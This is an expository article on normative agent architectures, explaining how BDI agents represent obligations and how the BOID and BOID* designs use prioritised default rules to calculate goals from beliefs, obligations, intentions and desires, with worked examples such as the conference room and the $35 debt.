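# Obligations as Goals in Normative Agent Architectures: BOID and Norm-Aware BDI Agents

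## BDI agents, norms, and why obligations were modelled as motives

A software agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. When many agents share an environment, such as an online market, each pursues its own goals, but the market still has to stay orderly. Since the 1990s, some computer scientists have approached this problem the way human societies do, with norms, which are rules about what an agent ought and ought not to do. This work grew into the field of normative multi-agent systems, which Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) define in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* as the intersection of research on normative systems and multi-agent systems.

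Several of the field's best-known designs add obligations to the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that decides what to do from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. An obligation in such an agent can produce a goal and conflict with the agent's desires and earlier plans. If these override the obligation, the agent knowingly violates it. This design raises the question of whether a program can have a positive duty, meaning a duty to do something rather than to refrain, without also acquiring an unbounded objective, one that always gives it a reason to do more.

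### The BDI agent

The BDI model goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose work on practical reasoning in the 1980s treated intentions as distinct from beliefs and desires. Suppose a traveller intends to catch a plane but would also like a nap. With only beliefs and desires, the traveller would have to weigh the nap against the plane again every few minutes. An intention settles the matter unless the traveller finds a reason to reopen it. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), who use the same example in *The BOID Architecture*, say that intentions make an agent's behaviour more stable and allow for its limited reasoning power. In 1988, Bratman, Israel and Pollack used the idea to design a program, IRMA. *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, by Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, describes IRMA as perhaps the prototype BDI architecture.

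In a BDI agent, beliefs, desires, goals and intentions are parts of the program. Beliefs are the agent's stored information about the world and itself, and they may be false. Desires are motives that arise inside the agent, and they may contradict one another. A goal is a state that the agent has adopted to bring about, and its goals must be achievable together. BDI logics express this consistency requirement as G(φ) → ¬G(¬φ), meaning that an agent with the goal φ does not also have the goal not-φ. An intention is a goal or plan that the agent committed to in an earlier decision.

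Early BDI theory often blurred desires and goals. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg point out that the 1991 report in which Rao and Georgeff introduced their BDI model translated desires directly into goals, and that later formal work gave little attention to how desires become goals. This omission is minor for an agent with a single source of motivation, but serious when promises and rules also motivate the agent, because something must then determine whether each of them becomes a goal.

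For the means to its goals, a typical BDI agent relies on a plan library, a finite set of ready-made plans that its programmer wrote in advance. Dignum, Morley and colleagues, in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, describe a plan as having three parts: an invocation condition (the event to which the plan responds), a context condition (what must be true for the plan to be usable) and a body (the actions to perform and the sub-goals to achieve). A plan for paying a bill might respond to the goal "this bill is paid", require that the account hold enough money, and consist of logging in to the bank, sending the transfer and filing the receipt. The agent then runs a loop:

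1. It takes an event from a queue. The event may be news from outside, a change in the agent's own beliefs, or a sub-goal that a running plan has raised.
2. It lists every plan whose invocation condition matches the event and whose context condition it believes to be true.
3. It chooses among these plans, either with further plans about how to choose or with a fixed strategy that the programmer built in.
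4. It adds the chosen plan to its intentions and carries on executing them.
5. It takes in new events from outside, drops whatever has succeeded or become impossible, and starts again.

A BDI agent normally selects plans from a library instead of inventing them, so its responses to obligations must come from that library too. It behaves almost reflexively if the programmer gives it short plans and frequent checks on the environment, whereas with long plans and rare checks it deliberates and then sticks to its course.

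This loop has no special way of handling obligations to other agents. The agent represents an unpaid bill as an ordinary belief and acts on it only if the programmer wrote a plan that responds to it.

### Norms, obligations, prohibitions and sanctions

There is no agreed definition of a norm. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) treat complete consensus as out of reach, because many disciplines use the word and ordinary speakers use it loosely. They do find common ground on its form, which usually includes a condition and an effect. One formula they take from social philosophy is roughly that a person of a certain kind, in a certain group, ought to perform a certain task in a certain situation.

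In agent design, an obligation is a requirement from outside the agent to do something or bring something about. It can come from a norm, a promise or a contract, and the agent is able to violate it. A prohibition is a requirement not to do something or bring something about. A sanction is a penalty for violating a norm, such as a fine, expulsion from a group or a loss of reputation.

Some authors distinguish obligations from norms. Dignum, Morley and colleagues reserve "obligation" for requirements that carry an explicit punishment, and give the example of an office where everyone arrives at nine. If people arrive then only because they have just dropped their children at school, the pattern is merely a fact. If nine o'clock is the office's accepted standard, it is a norm, and people keep to it during the school holidays too. Breaking it brings no direct punishment, though someone who always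 arrives at ten may slowly become an outsider. Once management makes nine o'clock a rule and docks an hour's pay for repeated lateness, arriving then is an obligation. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg also distinguish the two by origin. Norms come with membership of a group, whereas an agent usually incurs an obligation by its own act, as when it orders something and then has to pay.

Dignum, Morley and colleagues formalise this distinction by writing an obligation as a conditional, O(p | q), indexed with the agent who has the obligation, the party it is owed to, and the society that enforces the penalty. For example, q could be "the agent has ordered the book" and p "the seller has the money". The logic ranks possible situations by how much punishment they would bring on the agent, with less punishment ranking higher. The obligation holds if no situation with q but without p ranks above a situation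 with both, and p holds in the best of the situations where q holds. Ordering the book without paying is therefore still possible, but it ranks lower, and the agent can compare it with the alternatives. Obligations from one source must be consistent with each other, but obligations to different parties may conflict, so an agent can owe Bill one thing and Chris its opposite.

Dignum, Morley and colleagues argue that penalties alone don't fully explain why agents comply. If they did, an agent would obey only when the probability of getting caught, multiplied by the punishment, exceeded the cost of obeying. An agent that owed $35 and faced a one-in-five chance of a $100 penalty would keep the money, because it would expect to lose only $20 by defaulting. But a decent society, they observe, also has a norm of keeping one's obligations. An agent that has adopted this norm has a reason to pay even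 when the calculation favours default, while an agent that rejects it may still pay because the fine is too high. Two agents can therefore behave identically for different reasons, and may behave differently if the fine changes.

### Why let a program break a rule?

Many programmers would find this approach needlessly indirect. Broersen and colleagues report what they call the easy answer to why computer systems seldom contain explicit norms, which is that a program already models ideal behaviour and must never violate the rules, just as it must never fail. On that view, norms belong in the specification, and a program that meets its specification has no further need for them.

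In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (1995; earlier version 1992), Jones and Sergot argue that this stops being good enough when a system has to distinguish what ought to be the case from what is the case. The system then needs deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Their example is the library regulations at Imperial College. A library system that can represent only correct conduct cannot record that a book is three weeks late or work out what the borrower owes. The test applies to any system that has to deal with breaches, but it shows only that norms must be represented somewhere in the software, not that they must be represented inside the agent subject to them.

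Frank Dignum's *Autonomous agents with norms* (1999) sorted norms into private, contract and convention levels and sketched a BDI-based agent to handle them. As Broersen and colleagues summarise his argument, agents can violate obligations because they are autonomous. An autonomous agent makes its own decisions, and it has no decision to make about a requirement it cannot help fulfilling.

On its own this is close to a definition, and a designer who controls every agent in the system could reply that such autonomy is unnecessary. The more practical arguments are harder to dismiss. Dignum, Morley and colleagues give two reasons against building norms into an agent as fixed behaviour. Norms become obsolete as circumstances change, and agents meet other agents from systems with different norms, which nobody foresaw when writing the program. Andrighetto and colleagues add that a specification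 that rules out illegal behaviour leaves no way to specify what should happen when such behaviour occurs anyway. They also argue, on conceptual grounds, that a norm nobody could break, such as a ban on making a statement both true and false, is hardly a norm.

Conflict between obligations is the strongest of these practical reasons. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg describe a shopping agent with a budget of $50 that, through unlucky timing, comes to owe Amazon $40 and an eBay seller $35, and is also committed to buying at $28 through a broker, all for the same book. Any two of these cost more than the budget, so the agent cannot honour them all. An agent unable to violate obligations would have no way to proceed, but one that can violate them can choose which to honour. The choice matters because the penalties differ: a cancellation fee at Amazon, public damage to its reputation on eBay, and some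 private annoyance from the broker.

Around 2000, researchers called a program built on this view a "deliberative normative agent". It stores its norms as explicit representations, can communicate them to others and adopt new ones, and can decide to break a norm when that is the intelligent thing to do. The norms act as meta-goals, or goals about the agent's own processing. They can influence which goals the agent generates and selects, and which plans it draws up and chooses.

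The alternative is regimentation, which makes violation impossible. The usual example is a station gate that opens only for a valid ticket, as opposed to a train that anyone can board, where an inspector may fine those without one. Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe software of both kinds: ISLANDER, a tool for specifying electronic institutions in which agents can never violate the norms, and OperA, a framework in which each agent may ignore the organisation's goals or even rebel against them. Regimentation persisted as agents grew more elaborate. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, still name making prohibited actions unavailable as one of the two usual approaches, the other being to give the agent a set of rules it must follow.

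Regimentation has advantages over violable norms, which need someone to watch for breaches. Andrighetto and colleagues point out that the monitors may catch too few violations, and that agents may find ways to block sanctions or change the rules. A gate has fewer of these problems, although the same authors note that a determined passenger can still break it down.

The gate works for prohibitions, but it cannot enforce an obligation on an autonomous agent. The environment would have to make the agent perform the act, and the decision to act is the agent's own. Andrighetto and colleagues allow an exception for rigid interaction patterns in which control always lies outside the agents, but conclude that in other cases a system can only attach consequences to what agents do. For example, a buyer pays because the goods arrive after payment, or because the seller will otherwise refuse the next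 order. A buyer who cares more about other things will leave the bill unpaid.

### What a filter cannot do

The same asymmetry appears inside the agent. Many safeguards take the form of an action filter, a component that removes forbidden options from those the agent is considering but adds none. A filter is therefore not enough when the agent ought to do something it isn't already considering. Suppose a shopping agent has ordered a book and owes the seller $35 by Friday. On Wednesday its queue holds a price alert for another book and a request from its owner for a summary of the week's spending. The loop finds matching plans to place a bid, ignore the alert and write the summary. None of them pays the seller, because no event in the queue concerned the seller.

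A filter can only remove candidate plans, so if paying is not among the candidates, it will not be among the plans that survive. Making the filter stricter does not help. If the designer restates the duty as a prohibition, "do nothing else while a bill is outstanding", the filter removes the bid, the summary and even the option of ignoring the alert. No plans remain, so the agent sits idle until Friday, breaking no prohibition but leaving the debt unpaid.

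Dignum, Morley and colleagues supply the missing option by adding a new kind of event, called a deontic event, to the queue. When the agent comes to believe that the condition of one of its obligations is true (here, that it has ordered the book), it posts an event on its own queue saying that it now has an obligation to see the seller paid. The library contains plans that respond to such events. The simplest has a one-line body that tells the agent to achieve whatever the obligation requires. Executing that plan raises the sub-goal "the seller has the money", which matches the bank-transfer plan. Paying is then among the candidates, and the obligation has entered the loop at the same point as any other motive.

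A designer could get the same payment without obligations by writing a standing plan that settles every open bill. But the plan would then produce the payment, and the filter would still only remove things. The programmer would in effect have written a motive that the agent cannot weigh against anything else. Dignum, Morley and colleagues object to treating norms as a simple filter on goals for a related reason. An agent with such a filter would obey whenever it could, whereas they want the agent to decide, for reasons, whether to obey.

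So the event prompts the agent without compelling it. The agent may not have adopted the norm, or may judge that following it here would defeat the norm's own purpose. The norm may also clash with another duty or an existing intention, as when an academic who ought to attend a weekly seminar has an obligation to make a telephone call at the same hour. The agent may also respond with a plan that does not comply. The authors note that an unscrupulous agent might plan to evade a burdensome obligation, say by leaving the country. Even a willing agent will leave a debt unpaid if its library contains no way of paying or its account is empty, because it then has no usable plan for the goal.

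Dignum, Morley and colleagues worked with norms fixed in advance and said they had no complete solution for conflicts, only an approach that orders the competing considerations. Any agent of this kind has to settle four questions, which the $35 debt illustrates. First, which motive takes priority if the agent could also spend the money on something it desires? Second, how should it pay if one method is cheap and another breaks a different rule? Third, what is the deadline for payment, and what may the agent drop if time runs short? Fourth, when does it stop trying to pay? It could stop once the seller has the money, once payment has become impossible, or only when someone releases it from the debt. BDI researchers call the rule for this a commitment strategy.

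## How BOID calculates goals from beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires

Broersen and colleagues designed BOID, which stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, for an agent in a noisy environment that receives more input than it can deal with. The agent cannot act on all its motives, so its main difficulty is choosing which desires and obligations to follow, given what it believes and what it has already decided. BOID therefore first calculates one or more consistent sets of formulas, called extensions, that could serve as the agent's goals. It then passes one extension to a planner, which finds the means to achieve those goals.

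A priority function, ρ, settles conflicts by assigning a whole number to each of the agent's rules. When several rules could be used at once, the agent uses the one that ranks best. In the 2001 paper, the best rank is the lowest number. In *Goal Generation in the BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani, Hulstijn and van der Torre, 2002), it is the highest. The definitions below follow the 2002 convention, even for steps that come from the 2001 paper.

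### Observations and conditional rules

Each calculation starts from a set W of observations, which nothing the agent infers later can override, whereas beliefs can be overridden. *Desires and Defaults* (Thomason 2010, a working version of a paper first published in 2000) gives the example of a porch light. Thomason has a reason to believe the light is off, because he asked his daughter to turn it off, and a reason to believe it is on, because it was on when he last saw it. Either reason can override the other. If he walks outside and sees that the light is on, he can no longer doubt it. A BOID agent would put that observation in W.

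Everything else the agent believes or wants takes the form of conditional rules, in four sets: B for beliefs, O for obligations, I⁻ for prior intentions (the minus sign marks decisions from earlier rounds) and D for desires. The notation a ↪ w means "if a, then w", and the set a rule belongs to determines how to read it. In B, rain ↪ wet means that the agent believes it will get wet if it rains. In O, ordered ↪ paid means that an agent that has ordered a book ought to see the seller paid. An unconditional rule has the condition ⊤, which is always true. The formulas are written in propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not" and has no built-in way to express dates.

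### The calculation

The agent builds an extension E by adding the conclusions of rules one at a time. A rule a ↪ w is applicable to E when three things hold:

- a is in E, so the rule's condition is satisfied;
- ¬w is not in E, so adding w would not contradict anything already there;
- w is not in E yet, so the rule has something to add.

The 2001 definition lacks the last of these conditions. Taken literally, it leaves the best-ranked rule applicable after its first use, so the agent would apply that rule forever and never reach the others. The accompanying description makes clear that this is not intended, since a component that adds nothing new passes the extension to the next one.

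The procedure is then short:

1. Start with the observations and everything that follows from them logically.
2. Find all the rules that are applicable to the extension so far.
3. Take the one with the highest ρ, add its conclusion, and add whatever now follows logically.
4. Go back to step 2 with the larger extension, and stop when no rule is applicable.

Two rules may share the highest number. The agent then follows both possibilities separately, so the general definition works with a set of extensions, S, instead of a single one. Write Th(X) for everything that follows logically from X. For a BOID theory Δ = ⟨W, B, O, I⁻, D⟩ and a priority function ρ:

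- S₀ = {Th(W)}.
- Sᵢ₊₁ contains Th(E ∪ {w}) for every E in Sᵢ and every rule a ↪ w that is applicable to E and has no applicable rule ranked above it. It also contains, unchanged, every E in Sᵢ to which no rule is applicable.
- E is an extension of Δ if it belongs to some Sₙ for which Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ.

The calculation stops at a fixed point, where another round changes nothing. With a finite number of rules, the agent always reaches one, because it never removes a conclusion from an extension and each rule can therefore add its conclusion only once. If the observations are consistent, the extension stays consistent too, because no rule may add a formula whose negation is already present. BDI logics also require goals to be consistent.

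An extension is in principle infinite, because infinitely many formulas follow from any one formula. Broersen and colleagues therefore have the program keep only the conclusions it adds, or the rules it applies, and accept that it may run out of resources before it finishes. Because the program applies higher-priority rules first, an agent whose obligations outrank its desires has usually dealt with its obligations by the time it has to stop.

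After each addition, the agent rechecks all its rules, including its belief rules. Diagrams of BOID show this as feedback loops that carry the output of the obligation, intention and desire components back to the belief component. When beliefs rank highest, the agent works out what it believes will follow from each new goal before it considers adopting another. Feedback can also produce further motives, as when an obligation to help your neighbours triggers an obligation to tell them you are coming.

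The applicability test can remove a duty to act before the agent has fulfilled it. Suppose the agent has ordered a book and correctly believes that the seller has not been paid. If its extension contains ¬paid, the rule ordered ↪ paid can never apply, so the calculation does not produce the obligation to pay. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, discuss the same difficulty with a fence that the agent believes to be white and desires to be green. They treat the conflict as only apparent, because the belief concerns the present and the desire concerns the future, and they avoid it by using only abstract examples. A programmer needs concrete formulas, and so has to write one for "not paid yet" and an unrelated one for "paid by Friday". The calculation then works, but it does not represent time,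 which appears only in the names the programmer chose for the formulas.

### A room at a conference

The 2002 paper illustrates the calculation with a trip to a conference. The agent intends to go, it ought to take a cheap room, and it desires a room close to the conference site. It believes that no room is both. Five rules are enough to express this:

- Intention: ⊤ ↪ conference
- Obligation: conference ↪ cheap
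- Desire: conference ↪ close
- Belief: cheap ↪ ¬close
- Belief: close ↪ ¬cheap

In this example, the belief rules have the numbers 5 and 4, and the intention has 3. In a social agent, whose obligations override its desires, the obligation has 2 and the desire has 1. In a selfish agent, the obligation has 1 and the desire has 2. W is empty.

| Step | Social agent | Selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intention adds *conference* | The intention adds *conference* |
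| 2 | The obligation adds *cheap* | The desire adds *close* |
| 3 | A belief adds *not close* | A belief adds *not cheap* |
| 4 | The desire is no longer applicable, so the agent stops | The obligation is no longer applicable, so the agent stops |

The social agent ends with {conference, cheap, ¬close} and the selfish agent with {conference, close, ¬cheap}. At step 3, the social agent's desire for a close room is still applicable, since nothing in {conference, cheap} contradicts it. The desire fails only because the belief rule ranks higher and is applied first, adding ¬close.

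The selfish agent knowingly violates its obligation. Its rule conference ↪ cheap stays in the set O, and the extension contains both the rule's condition and the negation of its conclusion. Anyone inspecting the program can see that a norm applied and that the agent chose not to follow it.

If the obligation and the desire have the same number, neither rule takes priority when both become applicable after the first step, so S₂ has two members, {conference, cheap} and {conference, close}. The belief rules complete each of them, and the calculation ends with two extensions, the social agent's and the selfish agent's. Equal numbers would still give only one extension if the agent believed that cheap rooms close to the site were available, because applying the rules in either order would lead to {conference, cheap, close}.

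The example has two belief rules where ordinary speech needs only one, because BOID does not apply rules backwards. Suppose the programmer had written only close ↪ ¬cheap. After the social agent added *cheap*, no belief rule would apply, since *close* is not in the extension. The agent would then apply its desire and add *close*, which nothing contradicts. The belief rule's condition would then be satisfied, but *cheap* would already be in the extension and would block the rule. The agent would end up with the goal of a cheap room close to the site, while believing that close rooms are never cheap.

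In 2005, Broersen and colleagues proposed a test called a priori realism that rules out results of this kind for desires. If some of the desires that went into an extension are deleted, the agent must not then apply any belief rule that it did not apply in the full extension. For example, an agent may desire to finish a paper and to spend Saturday at the beach, and believe that if it goes to the beach it will not finish. Step-by-step calculation produces {finish, beach} as one extension. If the desire to finish is deleted, the agent goes to the beach and concludes that it will not finish. That conclusion is missing from the full extension, so the extension fails the test. Broersen and colleagues proposed the test as a constraint that any extension-based agent could be required to meet. The test does not change the calculation, so a designer still has to add a check on the results or write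 every incompatibility in both directions.

The same authors mention another gap, the lack of reasoning by cases. Suppose an agent desires to phone a client if a shipment has arrived, and is obliged to phone if it has not. It has a motive to phone either way. But if it does not know whether the shipment has arrived, neither condition is in its extension, so neither rule applies and phoning does not become a goal. They say few systems reason by cases because generating all the cases takes a lot of computation.

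### What came from Reiter and Thomason

BOID's rules and extensions come from default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980 to formalise conclusions that hold "normally". Standard logic has no good way of representing "birds fly", because adding penguins would create a contradiction. Default logic represents it as a rule: if something is a bird, and nothing shows that it does not fly, conclude that it flies. When such rules conflict, there may be several consistent sets of conclusions, each including everything the rules allow given the rest of the set. Reiter called these sets extensions, and his logic does not rank them.

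Reiter used default rules for beliefs, and Thomason applied them to desires as well. Thomason distinguishes a wish, which need not be feasible or consistent with other wishes, from a want, which has survived as a practical goal. A wish is a default, and a want belongs to the chosen extension. In the same way, a reason to believe that the porch light is on is a default, and the belief one finally settles on belongs to the extension.

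Combining belief and desire defaults in one system creates a problem that Thomason illustrates with a hiker. She thinks it will rain and that she will get wet if it does, and she would rather not get wet. If all the rules have equal priority, in one extension she stays dry in the rain because she wants to. Thomason calls this wishful thinking. He prevents it by disabling a desire whenever the beliefs whose conditions hold would jointly contradict it. BOID prevents it by ranking beliefs above desires, so the agent applies every available belief rule before it considers a desire. When desires conflict with each other, Thomason follows Reiter in allowing multiple extensions, which he reads as the alternatives open to the agent. The hiker could go home and change into dry clothes, which would mean walking for two extra hours, or she could stay wet and avoid the walk. Thomason expects logic only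 to lay out these choices.

BOID extends this system with conditional obligations and prior intentions. Its obligations are modelled on deontic action programs, a formalism that Eiter, Subrahmanian and Pick published in 1999. That formalism accepts only sets of actions that comply with every norm, so an agent always does what it is obliged to do. Broersen and colleagues object that obligations are useful in modelling behaviour mainly for describing violations, which cannot occur in such a system. In BOID, an obligation is a default like any other, and a conflicting default can override it.

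### Why whole extensions come before the choice

A simpler agent would settle each conflict as it arose by comparing the two incompatible motives and dropping one. Work on automated diagnosis takes roughly this approach and defines a conflict as a minimal set of items that cannot all hold together.

Dignum and colleagues had already described a case that this approach gets wrong. Al is obliged to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, and he cannot do both. There is also a norm that he should tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's task. This norm does not apply until Al decides against doing Bob's task, yet it should affect that decision. Suppose that skipping Bob's trivial task would do little harm, but failing to inform Bob would give Al a reputation for being unreliable. An agent that compares only the two tasks misses this, because the minimal conflict contains only the two obligations.

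BOID postpones the comparison until the consequences are in view. Al has obligation rules ⊤ ↪ bob and ⊤ ↪ chris, and a third one, ¬bob ↪ tell. His belief rules are bob ↪ ¬chris and chris ↪ ¬bob. If the obligations rank equally, the calculation yields two extensions:

- {bob, ¬chris}
- {chris, ¬bob, tell}

The duty to tell Bob appears in the second extension and can count against it. If Al also wants to avoid awkward phone calls, and this desire has the same priority as his obligations, there is a third extension in which he does Chris's task and doesn't tell Bob. This outcome would ruin his reputation, and Al can now inspect it before committing to anything.

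The translation loses the norm's reference to Al's intention. In the original case, he must speak up if he does not *intend* to do the task. BOID's formulas describe states of the world, so ¬bob means that the task will not be done. These conditions differ if Al intends to do the task but fails. Broersen and colleagues suggest that a richer language, with operators for belief, obligation, intention and desire inside the formulas, could express such norms.

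### Selecting, planning and updating

When there are several extensions, a component called I⁺, for new intentions, ranks them and picks the best. Broersen and colleagues list candidate methods: choose at random, settle beliefs before desires, minimise conflicts between beliefs, or take the largest extension, the smallest, the one with the most beliefs, the one with the most desires, or the one that overlaps most with the others. They concede that all of these have drawbacks, and say only that the agent must choose something because it has to act.

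Al's case shows how far these methods fall short of the reason for building whole extensions, since none of them weighs one consequence against another. An agent that counted the obligations it fulfilled would prefer {chris, ¬bob, tell}, which fulfils two, over {bob, ¬chris}, which fulfils one, because dropping Bob's task creates a duty to tell him and fulfilling that duty raises the count. The authors mention attaching losses and gains to the rules as a better-founded alternative, but leave it to further research.

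Selection fits into a loop that runs for as long as the agent does. The 2001 paper prints the loop for a single extension. With the selection step added, it reads:

```
set ρ
repeat
    S := calculate_extensions(observations, ρ)
    E := select(S)
    plan(E)
    update(B, O, I⁻, D)
until forever
```

The planner turns the selected extension into a schedule of actions. If it cannot find a feasible plan, I⁺ sends it the next best extension. In the update, the selected extension supplies the prior intentions for the next round. A goal that began as an obligation can therefore return as an intention and outrank new desires, even after the obligation has gone. The designer can prevent this by requiring the original motive to renew the goal.

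Planning also spreads behaviour over several rounds. For example, an agent that intends to go on holiday learns that its mother-in-law is in hospital, visits her, and can then return to its earlier intention. To an observer, it would seem to be responding to something that happened long before. The 2001 paper describes this delayed response as a possible effect of adding a planner and scheduler, but does not settle how the two parts interact.

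Thomason had pointed out a drawback of choosing goals before plans. He describes planning a trip with a list of places he definitely wants to visit. While working through the finances and the timetable, he finds that travel would cost too much and take up too much of the holiday, so he drops some of the places. He could not have known which desires to give up without doing some of the planning. His own system, BDP (beliefs, desires and planning), therefore combines choosing goals with planning.

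BOID receives feedback from its planner only when planning fails outright. Suppose the social conference-goer selects a cheap room, and the planner finds that the only one available is an hour's taxi ride from the site, at a fare that exceeds the saving. The plan is feasible, so the agent carries it out. The close room, which is in the other extension, would have cost less in total, but nothing prompts the agent to reconsider it. Broersen and colleagues acknowledge that BOID, unlike BDP, does not cover planning, but deny that this is a shortcoming in principle, because a separate component can map a selected set of goals to a plan. However, that component only determines how to reach the goals, so it does not help an agent whose choice of goals should have depended on the cost of the plan.

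### The prototype and the number of extensions

The 2001 paper reports two versions of a prototype in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules. In each cycle, the first version collects the applicable rules and applies the best-ranked one. Because every rule has its own rank number, this produces a single extension. The second version approximates the calculation of multiple extensions. It ranks the four components but not the individual rules, and takes conflicting rules within a component in the order they appear in the program. Prolog can then go back over those choices and generate other extensions.

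Both versions store an extension as a list of simple statements and their negations, and rule conclusions may not contain "or". A single rule therefore cannot conclude that a room is either not cheap or not close, which is a practical reason for writing this belief as two rules.

The authors ran the prototype on their own benchmark examples to see whether each type of agent behaved as expected. In one, taken from Thomason, the agent wants a long vacation, believes that it cannot get time off, and believes that without time off there will be no vacation. A realistic agent, which puts beliefs first, ends with {¬time off, ¬vacation}. An agent that puts desires first ends with {vacation, ¬time off}, which is wishful thinking. These tests confirm that the program carries out the definition on cases of a few rules each, but they don't show how fast it runs or how an agent with hundreds of rules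 would behave.

One conflict between equally ranked rules gives two extensions. Ten independent conflicts of this kind give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, extensions, and twenty give more than a million. Backtracking spares the program from storing them all, but a component that picks the best extension must still examine each one. Broersen and colleagues note that adding obligations and intentions to Thomason's logic dramatically increases the possible conflicts. Beliefs and desires alone allow three types of conflict, one within each kind and one between them. Four kinds of attitude allow fifteen.

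A complete ranking removes the problem because giving every rule a unique number always produces one extension. But it also decides every conflict in advance, so Al's options are never compared. The obligation with the higher number wins before the duty to tell Bob is considered. The designer has to decide how many ties to leave, and each tie that lets the agent compare consequences can double the number of extensions it must compare.

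Broersen and colleagues also observed in 2001 that the single-extension BOID is a fairly ordinary system of prioritised rules. It could run on an existing tool such as CLIPS, an expert system shell with a fast method for matching rules. Used this way, they say, BOID is a design heuristic that helps engineers group rules into components and choose priorities for the type of agent they want.

### BOID* and reasoning from purposes

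Thomason ended his discussion of beliefs and desires with a problem that priorities do not solve. An agent would like decaffeinated coffee and believes that it can have some only if some is available. Written as rules, these are ⊤ ↪ decaf in D and decaf ↪ available in B. The agent has no belief about what the café stocks, so no belief overrides the desire. It adds the desire to the extension, the belief rule fires, and it concludes that decaffeinated coffee is available. The feedback that helped the conference-goer leads to an unjustified conclusion here because BOID writes consequences and preconditions in the same way. The room not being close is a consequence of getting a cheap one, whereas the availability of coffee is a precondition of drinking it.

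Side effects cause a related difficulty. If you desire to go to the dentist and believe that this will hurt, the extension contains both the visit and the pain. You don't desire the pain, but an extension is a plain set of formulas that doesn't mark which are goals and which are only expected effects. A planner that treated the whole set as goals would try to cause the pain. Broersen and colleagues proposed in 2005 that only the belief component should pass its input through to its output, so that the obligation and desire components output only what their own rules produce.

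Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) take the separation further in *BOID\**. They trace both problems to the direction of the rules. In the original BOID, every rule runs from a condition that holds to a conclusion that follows. This suits beliefs, which should fit the world. Obligations and desires are meant to make the world fit them, so in *BOID\** their rules run from a purpose back to a means, as in "in order to save a life, you ought to help". They call this reasoning abductive, meaning that it goes from a result back to something that would produce it.

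In BOID*, goal generation works as before but uses only the forward rules for beliefs and prior intentions. Obligations and desires enter through a new component, goal deliberation. It starts from purposes that the agent holds without further reason, such as saving life, and builds chains backwards through means and preconditions until no more rules apply. The agent discards any chain containing something it is sure is impossible, and the priority function selects among the rest. Obligations affect the agent's actions only through its intentions, which it revises using the selected chains. It adds intentions that the chains support, discards those it knows to be infeasible, and demotes those that lose to more important goals.

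In the coffee case, the agent forms the intention to have decaffeinated coffee if it is available. Because the agent does not know whether the café has any, the intention stays inactive, and the agent forms no belief about the café's stock. If the agent is sure there is none, it instead intends not to have decaffeinated coffee.

The third reason for the change is that nothing in the original BOID accounts for how obligations are ranked. In an example adapted from the philosopher John Horty, an agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. The original BOID handles this if the obligation to help has a better rank than the obligation to meet. BOID* instead uses two chains. One runs from not breaking promises to meeting the friend, and then to the precondition that there was a promise. The other runs from saving life to helping, and then to the precondition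 that a child is drowning. The agent ranks saving life above keeping promises, so the second chain prevails. The agent then adds the intention "if a child is drowning, help" and demotes the old intention to go to lunch.

Ranking purposes is more informative than attaching a bare number to helping, since the same ranking would cover pulling someone from a fire or calling an ambulance. But the designer still has to supply the priority of life over promises as a number in ρ. Pandžić and colleagues intend to replace priorities with rules about when one kind of motive outweighs another.

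The definitions also need repair before anyone programs them. The formula for generating goals applies the rule with the lowest number first, as in 2001, but the higher number wins when the agent chooses between chains. The agent demotes an intention by setting its number to 0, which is correct if high numbers go first. Under the formula as printed, this instead puts lunch, with its 0, before any intention with a positive number, so the agent walks past the child. Using the 2002 convention throughout corrects this. The paper works through its examples by hand and mentions implementations only as directions for later work, so no program has yet tested the revised definitions.

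## Agent types: which attitude wins a conflict

The social and selfish agents choosing a conference room differed only in whether the obligation or the desire had the higher number. An agent type sets this order for whole components. For example, requiring ρ to rank every obligation rule above every desire rule settles conflicts between obligations and desires in advance. Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, argue that this is practical because in many applications designers don't know in advance which situations the agent will face. They therefore can't specify what it should do in each one, but they can still specify a strategy.

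### Fifteen kinds of conflict

Broersen and colleagues classify conflicts by the attitudes involved, which gives fifteen kinds, one for each non-empty combination of the four attitudes. Four kinds arise within a single attitude. For example, someone who ought to be honest and polite has a conflict of obligations if the honest answer would be rude. Of the others, six involve two attitudes, four involve three, and one involves all four. For example, a man has a conflict between an obligation and an intention if he ought to see his mother-in-law this weekend but already plans to attend a conference.

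In the conflict among all four attitudes, an agent intends to go to a conference and ought not to spend too much on it. It can keep the cost down by combining a cheap flight with a better hotel, or an expensive flight with a budget hotel. It desires the better hotel, but believes that the secretary has already booked an expensive flight. Removing any one of the four attitudes resolves the conflict. Without the belief about the flight, for instance, the agent could choose a cheap flight and the better hotel and still meet its obligation.

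Broersen and colleagues ran this case through their prototype's rules. An agent that ranks its obligations above its desires takes the budget hotel, and one that ranks its desires higher takes the better hotel and overspends. The printed rules produce the second result only if one adds the belief that an expensive flight and a better hotel together cost too much. Without that belief, nothing blocks the obligation, so the selfish agent ends up with the expensive flight, the better hotel and the goal of not spending too much. The conference-room example has the same gap.

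An agent type resolves only conflicts between different kinds of attitude. No ordering of the components can decide between honesty and politeness, since both are obligations.

### Why beliefs come first

The four components can be ranked in 24 ways, and both papers keep only the six that put beliefs first. Suppose an agent plans to drive to its mother-in-law's house and the car breaks down. If the intention overrode the belief that the car is broken, the agent would carry on as though the car worked. With beliefs first, it retracts the intention and everything it had derived from it. Ranking desires above beliefs would produce the wishful thinking that Thomason described, and Broersen and colleagues apply the same argument to obligations. An agent that ranked obligations above beliefs would conclude that it will make the visit because it ought to, and might then plan its weekend around a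 visit that cannot happen.

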